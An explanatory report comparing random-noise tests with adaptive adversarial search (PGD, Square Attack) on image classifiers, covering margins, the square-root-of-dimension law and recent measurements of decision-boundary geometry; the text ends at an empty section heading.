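# Random noise and adaptive search as stress tests of neural models

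## What random noise and adaptive search each test

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples. They then usually measure its accuracy on a test set of inputs not used in training. In a stress test, the tester alters the inputs and records whether the network still gives the right answers. The tester can draw the alterations at random, like static on a television picture, or run a search that uses the network's output after each alteration to choose the next.

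Interest in the difference between random noise and adaptive search goes back to experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each image. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised one network's error to 100%, while random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, raised it only to 5%. They called the altered images adversarial examples and suggested that these lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

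### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and returns a class. The length of the list is the dimension of the input, which is 784 for a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. In *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019), a positive score means one class, a negative score means the other, and the inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. With more classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

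Suppose a toy classifier takes a picture of four pixels, two above two. It adds the values of the top two pixels, subtracts those of the bottom two, and answers "outdoors" if the result is positive, since skies tend to be bright. If the top pixels are 0.6 and 0.5 and the bottom ones are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.2. A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to this input. For example, darkening both top pixels by 0.05 and brightening both bottom pixels by 0.05 lowers the score to zero.

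That perturbation has an L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel, of 0.05. Its L2 norm, the straight-line distance given by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.1. No perturbation that is smaller in either norm reaches the boundary, so these are the picture's two margins. Changing a single pixel by 0.2 would also reach the boundary, but both norms would then be 0.2. An L-infinity limit therefore allows small changes to every pixel at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes adversarial examples to this property, because if a model relies on many weak features, a small L-infinity change can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.

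The perturbation budget is the tester's limit on the size or kind of change allowed. An adversarial example is an input that a search has changed, within that budget, so that the model gets it wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of pixels grew. Extra pixels make random noise much less effective than search. To cause an error near a flat decision boundary, noise must be larger than a change found by search by a factor of roughly the square root of the input dimension.

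### Existence, frequency and cause

With a budget of 0.06 per pixel, darkening the top and brightening the bottom by the full 0.06 takes the toy classifier's score to −0.04 and flips its answer. Random noise within the same budget rarely flips it. When each of the four changes is drawn uniformly between −0.06 and 0.06, the answer flips on average once in 1,944 draws, because all four changes must be large enough and in the right direction.

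Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates the two matters in the same way. Whether any failure exists within the budget is a yes-or-no question about each input, and worst-case robustness is the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. How often failures occur is a question about probability, and it has no answer until somebody states a distribution. Zhao writes the chance that the answer holds as

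PR(x, γ) = E[ 1{f(x′) = f(x)} ],

where f now stands for the class the model returns, x′ is a randomly perturbed input within distance γ of x, and the bracket counts 1 when the answer stays the same and 0 when it changes. For an input that the model gets right, and whose correct answer the noise leaves alone, the failure rate under noise is 1 minus this number.

Adaptive search tests whether an adversarial example exists for a given input. Finding one settles the question, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. Showing that takes a mathematical proof. A random noise test measures how often the model fails when noise is added to its input.

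On real networks, the two tests can give nearly opposite results. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran both on a ResNet-18, a common image network, with standard training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network classified 94.85% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none under a 20-step adaptive search. It still classified 97.64% of noisy versions correctly when uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value was added to the images it had got right. For about nine in ten of those images, fewer than 1% of the noise draws caused an error.

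Whether a tester should care about the frequency of failures or the worst case depends on what will choose the inputs once the model is in use. Zhao considers the frequency more practical when nobody is trying to break the system, because safety engineering generally requires a risk below some threshold rather than zero risk. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for testing the worst case even without an attacker, because a determined adversary's inability to make a system fail is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not make it fail either.

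Neither random noise nor adaptive search alone can identify which feature caused a model's output to change. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, whether or not people can see it. A model relies on a feature to the degree that its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. A feature is spurious if it affects the output but is irrelevant to the correct answer. Noise disturbs everything at once, and a search returns one combination of changes that worked, sometimes through features that people cannot see. To find a cause, the tester has to vary a chosen feature while holding the others fixed, and can pick its values either at random or by search.

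### A random noise test, step by step

A random noise test draws its perturbations from a fixed distribution and takes no account of how the model responds. In outline:

1. Choose an input that the model classifies correctly.
2. Fix the distribution and the budget, for instance uniform noise of at most 0.06 per pixel.
3. Draw a perturbation, add it, and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.
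4. Run the model and note whether it errs.
5. Repeat with fresh, independent draws. The share of errors estimates the failure rate.

*BadWAM* (2026) studies attacks on models that predict a future scene and choose actions. It uses random noise, generated without the model's outputs or task feedback, as a baseline to test whether arbitrary visual corruption would cause the same failures. Optimised changes under the same budget were consistently stronger than the noise.

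Often a test finds no errors, but the result still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, so zero failures in n independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains this derivation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the same rule, for n above 30, to surgeons whose patients had so far had no complications.

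On the toy classifier, a tester who makes 1,000 draws has about a 60% chance of seeing no flip. The rule then gives a failure rate below 0.3%. That is correct, since the real rate is about 0.05%, but it doesn't show that no flip exists. The tester would need about 5,800 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a flip. Rarer failures soon become almost impossible to find this way. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

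The 3/n bound also holds only for the distribution the tester drew from. In the PRBench measurements, Zhang and colleagues raised the noise on the same ResNet-18 to a radius of 0.12, and 47% of the previously correct answers stayed correct under uniform noise, compared with 31% under Gaussian noise. Estimating a failure rate for real use therefore requires knowing what real disturbances look like. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues that the standard methods all assume a noise distribution that is rarely known in practice.

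### Searching with gradients

Adaptive search chooses each perturbation based on how the model responded to earlier ones. The standard version for image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to attack networks and to train them. PGD needs the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.

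1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Return to the budget: a pixel that has moved too far from its original value goes back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps restart from another random point.

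In symbols, with y the correct class and Π the return to the budget,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount. On the toy picture, three steps of 0.02 from the original lower the score from 0.2 to 0.12, then to 0.04, then to −0.04. Random draws achieve this about once in two thousand attempts. A fourth step would take each pixel 0.08 away from its starting value, and the projection would reduce that distance to 0.06.

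For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel values up to 255, they used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. A digit network that they trained to resist such changes kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Accuracy under a search is therefore an upper limit on worst-case robustness, because a more thorough search may lower it.

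They did find some reassurance that a search may not fall far short. When they ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better.

### Searching without gradients

Unlike PGD, random search does not need access to the model's internals. It makes random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the model's scores closer to a wrong answer. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this scheme, which it traces to Rastrigin in 1963, to build an effective attack. In each round, the algorithm changes a square patch at a random position in the current image, brings the result back within the budget, and queries the model for its class scores. It then subtracts the highest score of any other class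 from the score of the correct class. This gap is positive while the answer is right and zero at the decision boundary. The algorithm keeps the new image if the gap has narrowed and discards it otherwise, though a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the image is closer to the boundary in distance. The patches shrink on a preset schedule, and the run ends at the first wrong answer or when the query limit is reached, which is 10,000 in the basic schedule.

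Random search is easily confused with a random noise test, and Andriushchenko and colleagues add a footnote to say that their procedure differs from random sampling within the budget. Its rule for keeping a proposal makes it adaptive. By the five-hundredth query, the algorithm is working from an image shaped by hundreds of earlier responses. Without that rule, it would be blind sampling, which Zhang and colleagues warn in their DeepSearch paper often finds no adversarial example even after a huge number of queries. Because each query in a random search depends on earlier responses, the queries are not independent draws from one distribution, so 10,000 of them without success do not support a 3/n bound.

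### Two senses of "adaptive"

In the security literature, "adaptive attack" usually has another meaning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that someone constructs after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. A defence is any modification meant to make a model harder to fool. In this sense, a person adapts the attack by studying the defence and redesigning the search, whereas PGD and random search adapt by using feedback at every step. This report uses "defence-aware attack" for an adaptive search redesigned for the particular defence under test.

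An off-the-shelf PGD run is thus an adaptive search but not a defence-aware attack, so its results can mislead. Some defences distort the gradients, which makes PGD miss adversarial examples that still exist. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows this can recover by querying the model without gradients or by changing the loss. They also recommend trying random noise as a sanity check, since noise that finds failures the search missed suggests that the search is not working properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concludes that defence-aware attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the given defence.

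### When a changed answer is an error

To count failures under noise or search, a tester must know the correct answer for the changed input. After the full perturbation of 0.06, the toy classifier's top pixels sum to 0.98 and its bottom pixels to 1.02. The classifier's new answer is wrong if the task is to say whether the scene is outdoors, because the scene has not changed, but it is right if the task is to say which half of the picture is brighter.

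Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of an adversarial example: a changed input on which the model's answer differs from its answer on the original, from the correct answer for the changed input, or from the correct answer for the original. These definitions agree when the model answered the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the correct answer. Most tests rely on the second condition, but it fails when large changes are allowed. Mądry and colleagues note that changing each pixel by more than 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

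Much smaller changes can also break the assumption. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They then took a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep giving the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered images within that limit to change which digit people would read, and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. A test that counts only changed answers as errors would have scored the classifier's unchanged answers as correct, even when people read a different digit.

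## Image classifiers: why the boundary is near in one direction and far in most

A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny change found by search, because only the part of a perturbation that points toward the decision boundary brings the input closer to an error. When an input has thousands of dimensions, random noise is spread across thousands of directions, so very little of it points toward the boundary. A search can find a perturbation that points almost entirely toward it. For a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, simple algebra shows how much smaller the searched perturbation can be. Real networks have curved boundaries, but the linear calculation still predicts much of what researchers have measured on them.

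### Noise and search at a flat boundary

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x + b. It multiplies each of the d pixel values in x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The score changes fastest along the direction of w, so the shortest route to the boundary runs along that direction, and the margin, as an L2 distance, is

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

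Take the length of a perturbation to be its L2 norm. A search that steps straight toward the boundary closes the distance by the full length of its step. Suppose that a tester instead adds Gaussian noise, an independent draw for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that average s², so the length itself is close to s√d. The movement toward the boundary is a weighted sum of the same draws, with the entries of w/‖w‖ as weights. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the movement is again normal with standard deviation s, however large d is. The noise crosses the boundary when it moves the input by more than r in the right direction, and the probability of that is

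P(crossing) = Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). For noise of typical length 1, s, the standard deviation in any one direction, is therefore 1/√3072, or about 0.018. If the image's margin is 0.23, the noise is more than four times as long as the margin, but to cross the boundary it must move the image 12.7 standard deviations in one particular direction. The probability of that is about 10⁻³⁷. A search that has found the direction needs a step of only 0.23.

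The protection comes from the large number of dimensions. On the four-pixel classifier described earlier, noise with the same ratio of length to margin crosses the boundary in about one draw out of three. The protection also depends on the noise having no preferred direction. If the average of the noise shifted by 0.23 toward the boundary, half of the draws on the CIFAR-sized image would cross it.

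The same formula gives the noise length needed for a given share of draws to cross the boundary. For 16% to cross, s must equal the margin, so the noise must be √d times as long as the margin. For 1% to cross, s can be smaller by a factor of 2.33, so in 3,072 dimensions the noise must be about 24 times as long as the margin. In both cases the length grows with √d.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that the boundary is near in one direction and far in most for linear classifiers, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They drew noise uniformly from a sphere and asked how large the sphere could be before more than a fixed share of draws changed the answer. For a share of 1%, they showed that the radius is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance from the input to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions.

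An artificial task illustrates the result. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and the images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall. No linear classifier can separate the classes by the direction of the line, but one that adds up the pixel values gets every image right using brightness alone. Its margin is 0.1 at every image size, and no other linear classifier that gets every image right has a larger average margin. At 50 by 50 pixels, the random noise had to be at least 15 times longer than the margin before 1% of draws changed the classifier's answer.

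For images of two by two pixels, a quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line. Its margin is 0.71, because the only way to fool it is to change the line. A small margin can therefore be a sign that a classifier relies on a weak feature. A noise test on large images would reveal little of this, since moderate noise barely affects the brightness classifier.

### Searching in a small part of the input

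Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study the range between pure noise and full search. They choose m directions at random and search the subspace those directions span for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. With m = 1, the search follows a single random line both ways until the answer changes. With m = d, the number of input dimensions, it is an ordinary search.

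At a flat boundary, the result follows from a projection. Only the part of the shortest route that lies inside the subspace is of use to the search. A random subspace of m dimensions captures, on average, a share m/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, so the useful part has a length of about √(m/d). A step of length L in the best allowed direction then moves the input about L√(m/d) toward the boundary, and the smallest change that succeeds is

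r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r.

Along one random direction, the distance to the boundary again follows the √d law. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. The square root is 388, which Fawzi and colleagues round to 400, so a tester who follows one random direction must travel about 400 margins. If the tester can combine ten random directions, the distance falls to about 123 margins.

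When the search is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions, about 1,500 of them, the boundary is ten times as far away as in the full space. The distance grows only with the square root of the reduction in dimensions, so if the original distance is tiny, a change ten times larger may still be invisible. To demonstrate this, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", a subspace with about 1/228 of the dimensions. They found a mixture of words too faint to see that made a network classify an image as "pineapple". The theorem does not strictly cover this example because the subspace was not random.

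Practical attacks show the same thing. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that a search method called SimBA succeeds more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000, or 1.1%. An attacker who controls only a small, arbitrary part of the input may therefore still be able to change the classifier's answer.

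The exponent depends on how the tester measures size. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports experiments with subspaces made of random pixels and of random orthogonal directions. For a budget ε in the Lp norm, the success of a search depended on

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the L2 norm, q is 2, which gives the square root again. For the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each pixel, q is 1. A search confined to 1% of the pixels must therefore change each of them a hundred times as much as a search over the whole image, because each pixel contributes only its own share.

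### How flat the boundary must be

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues had to specify how curved a boundary can be before the law fails. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. R is the smallest such radius over the whole boundary, and the curvature is 1/R. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

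The law holds for curved boundaries if the radius of curvature R is at least about 5(d/m) times the margin r. A rough calculation explains the factor d/m. Over a distance t, a surface of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about t²/2R. A search in the subspace travels a distance of √(d/m) r, over which the boundary bends by about (d/m)r²/2R. This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m)r/2.

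The condition requires a radius of at least 500 margins for a search over 1% of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 for a single random direction on ImageNet. It applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained classifiers: LeNet, a small early network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per classifier, they measured the distance to the boundary within random subspaces containing between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, then divided it by the distance the law predicts. The average ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.10. At a hundredth of the dimensions, the ratio was 1.04 for both VGG networks, with a standard deviation below 0.1. For the digits it was 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The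 spread is larger because a hundredth of the digits' 784 dimensions is only about eight, so the result depends more on which subspace is drawn.

That strongly supports √(d/m) down to 1% of the dimensions. The evidence for a single random direction is weaker. Fawzi and colleagues show one ImageNet photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F classifies as an artichoke after a long random step, a shorter step found by searching combinations of ten random directions, or a very short step found by a full search. Because curvature is difficult to estimate directly in so many dimensions, they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except at the corners. The curvature they estimated from some of the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition for a search over a thousandth of the dimensions.

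### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If noise and search both meet the same nearly flat boundary, the results of one test should predict the results of the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out this relationship in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start from the error set, all the inputs the model gets wrong. A noise test estimates what share of the noise lands in that set, and a search looks for the point in the set nearest the original image. On this reading, an adversarial example is an ordinary member of the error set that lies close to that image.

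When the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, the share of errors μ under noise of standard deviation σ is Φ(−r/σ). Solving for the margin gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and is negative when μ is below one half. Suppose that a linear model errs on 1% of draws when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, there must be an error at distance 0.23. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it does determine how far away the noise lands. In three dimensions a typical draw lies about 0.17 from the image, nearer than the closest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it lies 5.54 away, so a 1% error rate at distance 5.54 implies an error more than 20 times closer.

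Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a search during training (adversarial training). For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of draws caused an error, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors were further away than its performance in noise implied. PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so part of that difference could come from closer errors it missed.

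Individual images can depart from the formula by much more. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph, with σ at 0.08, were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and a search aimed at a chosen class found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would fall on the wrong side. Either the indri boundary curves away from the image, or noise changed the photograph's label much more often than the poodle errors alone suggest.

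Part of the argument holds for an error set of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the median distance to an error is largest when the error set is a half-space, where it equals this bound. By this bound, a network that errs on 1% of draws at σ = 0.1 has errors within about 0.23 of at least half of its noisy images, whatever its architecture or training.

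This guarantee applies to the noisy images. The clean image may be several units away from them, and the inequality does not limit its distance from the nearest error. When Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each, the five networks they tested were already close to the limit. To move errors much further from noisy images, a network would have to make fewer errors in noise. With σ at 0.6, keeping the nearest errors more than 5 units away would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

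A noise test that finds errors is therefore very informative, since even a 1% error rate means that much smaller harmful changes probably exist. Finding no errors is much less informative. After 1,000 clean draws at σ = 0.1, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 0.27 away. A million clean draws would raise that distance only to 0.45, while the noise moves the image about 5.54. If the boundary curves toward the image somewhere, the nearest error may be closer than these figures suggest.

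### How a small margin stays hidden

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turned the argument into a statement about what random testing can detect. For a flat boundary at distance ε, and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, they prove that

P(crossing) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a margin of 0.23 in a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, in line with the Gaussian calculation. If the ratio of noise to margin is fixed, the chance of a failure shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, so the number of draws needed to see one grows exponentially.

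They then measured how often random noise caused errors on images known to be vulnerable to a small change. For the smaller datasets they trained a separate network on each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used trained ResNet50 and VGG19 networks. They first searched for a small change to an image that altered the network's answer. They then tried 2,000 random changes on the same image, drawn from a ball several times as large, and counted the image if any of them caused an error. The table gives their results on test images, with the median over pairs of classes for the first three datasets.

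| Dataset | Images that a search could flip | Of those, flipped by noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

As the theory predicts, noise finds the fewest weaknesses on ImageNet, which has by far the most dimensions. But the theorem underestimates how often noise finds them. On CIFAR-10, with noise up to ten times the margin, it predicts that 2,000 draws would expose weaknesses in at most about one image in 5,000, but they did so in two in five. The difference could arise because the boundary bends toward the image or because the search missed the shortest path to the boundary. If the true margins were about 1.6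 times smaller than the search reported, even a flat boundary would give roughly the observed figure.

Sutton and colleagues also found that a small gap between the classes keeps random noise from revealing a classifier's weakness to well-aimed steps. In a simplified model, each class fills half of an n-dimensional ball, and a gap separates the flat faces of the two halves. When n is large, most of a half-ball's volume lies at a distance from its flat face that shrinks like 1/√n. The distance that random noise moves a point toward the boundary shrinks at the same rate. If the two faces touch, these distances stay comparable, so noise changes the classification of a steady share of points however large n becomes. With any fixed gap, noise eventually stops changing classifications as n grows, although a short, well-aimed step still crosses the boundary.

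The two groups disagree about training on noise. Sutton and colleagues report that even large noise during training barely reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images that a search could flip, and badly hurt accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately increased the distance to the nearest error, and their ImageNet network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on clean images when trained with σ up to 0.4. Both results can be true, because a search may still reach a boundary that has moved somewhat further away.

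### Where the flat picture fails

The clearest exception Ford and colleagues found is the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. By the half-space formula, such a network should also do better in noise, but this one did worse than an ordinary network in most noise tests.

| Test on handwritten digits | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
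|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, rate 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise kept to the 100 main directions in which digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifting of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Most pixels in these images are already close to one or the other, so a threshold near the middle removes any change of up to 0.3, but not larger ones. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3. Thresholding also makes the network's response extremely non-linear, so the link between noise errors and margins no longer holds. A tester who only searched within the budget would have missed the weakness that ordinary noise exposed.

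Recent measurements show that the boundary departs from flatness in a different way. If it were a single flat surface, every direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to it and never reach it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the boundary in those directions. They studied two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeated the search until they had covered 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.

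The boundary was close in all of these directions. With ordinary training, a step of 0.1 along the first direction cut accuracy from 95.25% to 51.43%, and the same step along the tenth cut it to 83.82%. A step of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions cut it to zero. Flat boundaries cannot account for this, because with ten classes an image has at most nine boundaries with other classes, and if all nine were flat, the search would find no new directions after the ninth. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions near an image, contrary to the early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that they sit in isolated pockets.

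Fifty directions are still few among 3,072. Only about an eighth of the length of random noise lies in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so if the other directions make no difference, the noise must be roughly eight times as long as the distance to the boundary within that subspace to cross it. For a single direction, the factor would be 55. Noise is therefore somewhat more likely to cross than it would be with one flat boundary, but a search still has a large advantage.

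Margins of this size are also consistent with the PRBench results, in which uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value rarely caused errors on a different CIFAR-10 network. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.017, so an image with a margin of 0.1 is almost six standard deviations from a flat boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also found notably more curvature within the searched subspaces than within random ones. This helps explain why the flat formula worked so well for Fawzi and colleagues, who searched in random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near the images and moved it farther from them. After this training, a step of 0.5 along the first direction reduced accuracy from 90.83% on clean images to 65.4%.

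This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that the adversarially trained network fitted the flat prediction worst, because a boundary can be nearly flat close to the image and bend further away. Paiton and colleagues examined the boundary where it comes closest to the image, often less than one unit away, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image more than five units.

### Newer vision models

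Most of the networks in the 2016 and 2019 experiments are now of historical interest, but adaptive search can still reach the boundary in networks trained with more recent methods. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to one class with high confidence. They started from images of random noise and used gradients to alter each one until the network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images spanned.

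In a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the region of images assigned to a class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so its region was defined as the images that closely matched a written description. That region spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of a single class spanned about 20. CLIP's regions were as large for a string of random letters as for a real description such as "a photo of a bedroom".

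Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region filling almost all of the available dimensions must pass close to every image. In a toy model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions kept higher accuracy under search, and their regions lay further from the test images. The dimension estimate needs some caution, because each sample began as independent noise, which already spans every dimension, and a short search would leave most of that variety in place. The high estimate may therefore partly reflect the fact that a short search succeeds from almost any starting point.

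Newer models also differ in how well they withstand noise and other common image damage. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), vision transformers, a newer design, were generally more robust than ResNets to changes such as blur, fog and compression. Within the CLIP family, larger models were generally less robust than smaller ones. DINO v2, trained on images without captions, withstood Gaussian noise better than a CLIP model of the same design but did worse on several other kinds of damage.

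## ImageNet models under biased noise: how typical a worst-case failure is

Researchers disagree about what a failure found by adversarial search means for a system that nobody is attacking. The failure may be isolated, or it may belong to a broad region of errors that ordinary disturbances could also reach. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) measures how isolated a failure is by sampling noise biased slightly toward the perturbation that the search found.

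Rossolini first tested plain random noise on photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, drawing up to 700,000 perturbations of a fixed size for each photograph and counting it as a failure if even one caused an error. Searches with the same budget caused errors on many more photographs, and the two counts became comparable only at large budgets. By the 3/n rule, a photograph with no errors in 700,000 draws has a failure rate below about 4.3 in a million. But the absence of errors does not show whether the noise came close to the error that the search found.

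### Leaning the noise toward the searched direction

To measure this, Rossolini takes the searched perturbation and shrinks it to an L2 length of 1, which leaves only its direction, v. Each draw then adds κ times v to Gaussian noise z, with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value, and rescales the sum to the size r of the original perturbation. The directional perturbation risk is the share of draws that cause an error:

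R(x; v, κ, r) = P[ f(x + r · ξ/‖ξ‖) ≠ y ], with ξ = κv + z.

Here f gives the network's answer, y is the correct class, and ‖ξ‖ is the size of ξ in the budget's norm. When κ is 0, the noise has no preferred direction and the risk is an ordinary failure rate under noise. As κ grows, the draws gather around v until each one is nearly identical to the perturbation the search found. A high risk at small κ means that the search found a broad region of failure, while a risk that rises only at large κ means that the region is narrow.

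Rossolini proposes a reference value of κ = d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet's 150,528 values this is 19.7, which Rossolini rounds down to 19, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 7. The random part of an ImageNet draw has a length of about √d, or 388, so the shift toward v is comparatively small. The draw is about 87 degrees from v, compared with an average of 90 for unbiased noise. Rossolini also ranked images by their risk at different values of κ and compared each ranking with the one at κ = 0. Agreement was strong at κ = 2, weaker at κ = 10, and beginning to fall quickly at the reference value.

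The reference value is even further from ordinary noise than these comparisons suggest. Unbiased noise has a standard deviation of 1 along v, so the chance that it reaches 19.7 in that direction is about 10⁻⁸⁶. The risk at the reference value therefore measures how strongly the network reacts to noise with a slight bias in a harmful direction, not how often ordinary noise causes errors. Rossolini calls the value a convenient reference point and does not base the conclusions on its exact size.

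### Stronger searches, narrower failures

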